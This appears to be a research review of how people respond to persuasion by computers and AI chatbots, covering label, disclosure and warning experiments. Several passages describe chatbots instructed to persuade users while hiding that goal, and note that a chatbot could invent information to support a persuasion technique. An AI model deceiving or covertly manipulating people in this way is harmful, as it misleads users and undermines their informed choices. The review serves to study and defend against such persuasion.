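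People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. The classic experiment, from 1994, tested whether they are similarly polite to computers. A desktop computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, quizzed them and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated it on the same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave it higher ratings, though in interviews they denied having been polite to it, according to *Mobile Health Interventions*.

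Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports the first direct replication, with 132 people in the Netherlands.

| Where people rated the computer | Original rating | Replication rating |
|---|---|---|
| On the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| On an identical computer in another room | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The original study had about ten people per group, and the difference between groups was roughly 1.6 standard deviations. The replication found a difference of −0.03, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out a difference near the original.

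Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. In the early 1990s, students used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new to them. Heyselaar also cites a study in which people chatted with a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. If Heyselaar is right, people may stop responding socially to today's chatbots as they get used to them.

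But the effect may never have been as large as the original experiment suggested, since an experiment with 20 people can easily overestimate an effect. The novelty explanation also fits some of the evidence poorly. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried handheld computers or a smartphone. None had used a handheld computer before, yet they were not polite to the devices. Heyselaar also treats a robot in 2016 as new and robots in 2021 as familiar, although few people had much experience of robots in either year.

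Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people in 2022 were polite to both computers because they assumed the two were connected. The replication left out the original experiment's third group, which gave its ratings on paper, so it can't show whether people were polite to both computers or to neither.

The replication refutes the claim that everyone automatically treats every computer socially. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the experiment deliberately avoided social cues. The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and expressed no emotions, whereas a chatbot may say "I" and express emotions. The experiment on returning a computer's favours came from the same research programme and was also small, so it warrants similar caution.

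### Why people might resist a machine

A machine has no needs, can't be let down and can't think badly of anyone. Techniques that rely on people caring about the asker's needs, disappointment or opinion of them should therefore be weaker when the asker is a machine, unless people are thinking of its owner.

There is some evidence that people worry less about a machine's opinion of them than about a person's. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. In the Russian experiment on moral dilemmas, people often hid their private answers from a human group but hardly ever from an AI.

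However, not caring what a machine thinks could also make people easier to persuade, because they have less reason to defend an opinion in front of it.

### When people argue back less

In experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung, described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people were more open to persuasion when they thought their partner was an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told them they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant, but a language model always wrote the replies and argued against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

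Tomaino explains this by proposing that arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it had no real opinion, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Their messages contained fewer negations, fewer uses of "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own side.

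The advantage of the AI label shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. Tomaino reports that it disappeared when people received a single message they couldn't answer. These results support the explanation, because each change affected people's desire or opportunity to argue.

Tomaino gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The choice of when to exercise also has low stakes. A chatbot that attacks someone's politics may provoke an argument even if that person thinks the chatbot will never change its position. University of Michigan researchers found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026). But people who dislike a chatbot may still not bother to argue with it.

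People may also be more open to a written message if they think an AI wrote it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments by Lu, Tormala and colleagues, who gave people a message against their own view on an issue such as vaccination. Readers were more receptive to the same text when the researchers attributed it to AI rather than to people. This does not necessarily contradict Tomaino, because people can be willing to consider an opposing view without adopting it.

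In a debate experiment with GPT-4, people agreed more with opponents they believed were AI. FBK Magazine reports that the researchers cautioned that people who had just changed their minds may have decided that such a persuasive opponent must be a machine. Tomaino's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers randomly assigned the persuader's label.

### What an AI label does to a message

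In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author. On average, support rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

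| Comparison | Difference in persuasion | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with human label | −1.0 points | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| AI label compared with no label | +0.1 points | −1.7 to 2.0 |

The comparison with unlabelled messages is more relevant to laws that require AI labels, because human messages would normally carry no label. It suggests that an AI label reduces persuasion by less than a fifth, if at all. Compared with a label crediting a human expert, the AI label could reduce persuasion by almost a third. Older people responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, but age was the only one of the five characteristics tested that made a difference.

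Few people had firm opinions on the policies, and the label described the AI as an expert. A plain label on a more personal or emotional message might have a larger effect. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people may find factual arguments credible whoever writes them.

Labeling a source as AI seems to affect what people think of it more than what they do with its advice. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which people considered a source less competent when they learned it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. In another study, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI, though such judgments don't measure whether the arguments changed people's minds.

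People may also overlook a label. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which an AI label made little difference to ratings of nutrition advice. Only about 42% of the people who saw the label remembered that the text had mentioned any source. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

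The evidence from conversations is less consistent. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they thought it was a machine or a person. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people advised by humans could not tell whether their adviser was human, and 53% guessed AI. Their guess made no difference to how often the adviser persuaded them.

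These results don't fit Tomaino's well, since people in a conversation can argue back. The conspiracy experiments may differ because people usually write down the reasons for their belief before they talk to the AI, so the label has less chance to stop them from making a case for their own side. Researchers could test this by varying both the label and whether people give their reasons first.

### Knowing what the machine wants

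A person can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing that a campaign has told it to change their mind. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr distinguished between these two kinds of knowledge in a preregistered experiment with 1,500 UK adults. They ran it in July 2026, just before an EU rule began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with AI.

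Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
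|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

Disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (interval 4.4 to 9.2, *d* = 0.25). The plain label had almost no effect, and the results ruled out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

The label failed largely because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% knew this, and almost 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore shows that labeling an obvious chatbot does little, though a label might do more on a social media account that passes as a person.

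It is less clear which part of the fuller disclosure worked. All three groups already knew the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they had some idea of its goal. Learning that the chatbot had been ordered to hide that goal may have had a large effect by itself, because it showed people that the campaign was trying to deceive them. An honest campaign that disclosed only its aim might lose less influence.

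People who saw the instructions reported arguing back about half a point more on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot colder, but were not significantly angrier. This fits Tomaino's explanation, since knowing that someone is trying to persuade them may give people a reason to argue, even with a machine. But they answered these questions after reporting their opinion, so not having changed their minds may have led some to say that they had argued back.

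The disclosure could also have made people reluctant to admit that the chatbot had influenced them. Even so, about half the shift remained. The experiment may underestimate how much disclosure protects people in everyday life, because participants had to complete at least two exchanges, whereas a voter who read those instructions could close the chat.

### A short warning about AI

People may become more careful even without seeing a chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences, given before political conversations. It explained that language models can make mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

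Across two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the shift in people's views by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the first, people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points. In the second, people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the same warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which was just short of statistical significance.

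The warning probably reduces persuasion, but the estimate that it does so by about half is less certain than the interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.1 points. People who saw no warning shifted by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction looks closer to a quarter. This calculation is rough because the two averages weight the two experiments differently. As in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, some of the 8.4 points may also come from people correcting careless first answers, because the models usually argued against those answers. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than either estimate.

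In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for. This reduced the shift by 3.5 points, almost the same as the general warning did. With 1,216 people, the experiment could have missed a further effect of up to about 3 points. The general warning may have been enough to make people look for bias, especially since the model's position would soon become obvious.

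The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which suggests that they became more careful in one conversation without rejecting the technology. But the researchers did not test whether the warning also made people less receptive to accurate corrections, such as those in the conspiracy experiments, and one that blocked good and bad arguments equally would be of limited use. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* mentions research in which people who knew more about AI were less susceptible to it, but such people may differ in many other ways.

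This warning worked, whereas the warnings for writing assistants and sycophantic chatbots failed, and the labels that Salvi and colleagues tested on sponsored books had limited effect. Warnings may work better when people already have an opinion to defend. In the political conversations, the model usually argued against what people had just said they believed, so they knew what to resist. Someone choosing between unfamiliar books has no such opinion, and someone using autocomplete may never notice an argument to resist.

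### A theory for machines that persuade

Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn how persuaders work and use that knowledge to respond when they recognise an attempt to influence them. The persuader knows about the person, the subject and the available tactics.

Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, adapt these ideas to AI in their Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. Cialdini's principles list methods that a persuader can use. The new model instead starts with the information that an AI has, because a language model writes its own replies and researchers can't fully script them. The theory divides that information into three kinds:

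- Self-knowledge is what the AI has been given about its own role, personality and abilities.
- User-knowledge is what it has about the person, including earlier conversations.
- Context-knowledge covers the subject, the setting and methods of persuasion.

The information a chatbot has shapes what it says, which affects what people think of the chatbot and its message, and so whether it persuades them. A chatbot can't remind someone of a promise unless it has a record of that promise, and it needs information about other customers to make an honest appeal to social proof. A developer could therefore limit a technique by withholding the information it requires, although the chatbot could still make that information up.

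In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices with a chatbot based on GPT-4. They were more likely to follow its recommendations when it was given more information about the user or the subject. Giving it an assertive, outgoing personality had no significant effect, but the experiment was small and may not have changed its personality enough.

The result for the AI's knowledge of the user differs from that of the political experiments, where personal information added little. The subject may explain the difference, since a good exercise plan depends on the person's age and habits, while the case for a housing policy is much the same for everyone. This comparison is uncertain because the sample was small, and the test did not measure how information about the user changed the AI's methods of persuasion.

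The new theory also treats users' understanding of persuasion as only one of many background factors, alongside culture and familiarity with AI. The experiments on disclosure and warnings suggest that this knowledge should be more central, because changing it greatly reduced persuasion while the chatbot's own information stayed the same.

### What this means for each technique

These findings lead to different predictions for different techniques. Most of these predictions are untested, because the experiments on labels and disclosure measured opinions and did not vary how a chatbot made a request.

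| Finding | Techniques it should affect most | Expected result with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| People apply social rules to computers automatically | Favours, flattery, door-in-the-face | About as strong as with a person |
| Social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar | Favours, flattery, door-in-the-face | Weaker with experienced users |
| A machine can't judge people or be let down | Low-ball, promises to the asker, group pressure | Weaker |
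| People argue back less with a machine | Factual arguments, expert advice | Stronger in conversation |
| An AI label alone has little effect | Factual arguments | About the same with or without a label |
| Disclosed intent and warnings increase resistance | Commitment escalation, invented deadlines | Weaker |
| Information about the user makes advice more persuasive | Appeals to consistency, liking through similarity | Stronger if the AI remembers the user |

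If foot-in-the-door works through self-perception, it should be the technique that depends least on whether people know the asker is a machine. Disclosing the asker's intent is more likely to weaken it, because people would then see that one request is leading to another.

Disclosure should also weaken the low-ball, since people who know the price will rise are no longer agreeing to the lower price. It may do less against flattery, which can work even when people have reason to doubt it. A warning that AI can mislead should weaken social proof and scarcity more than a label that only identifies the AI would, because the warning gives people reason to doubt the claims.
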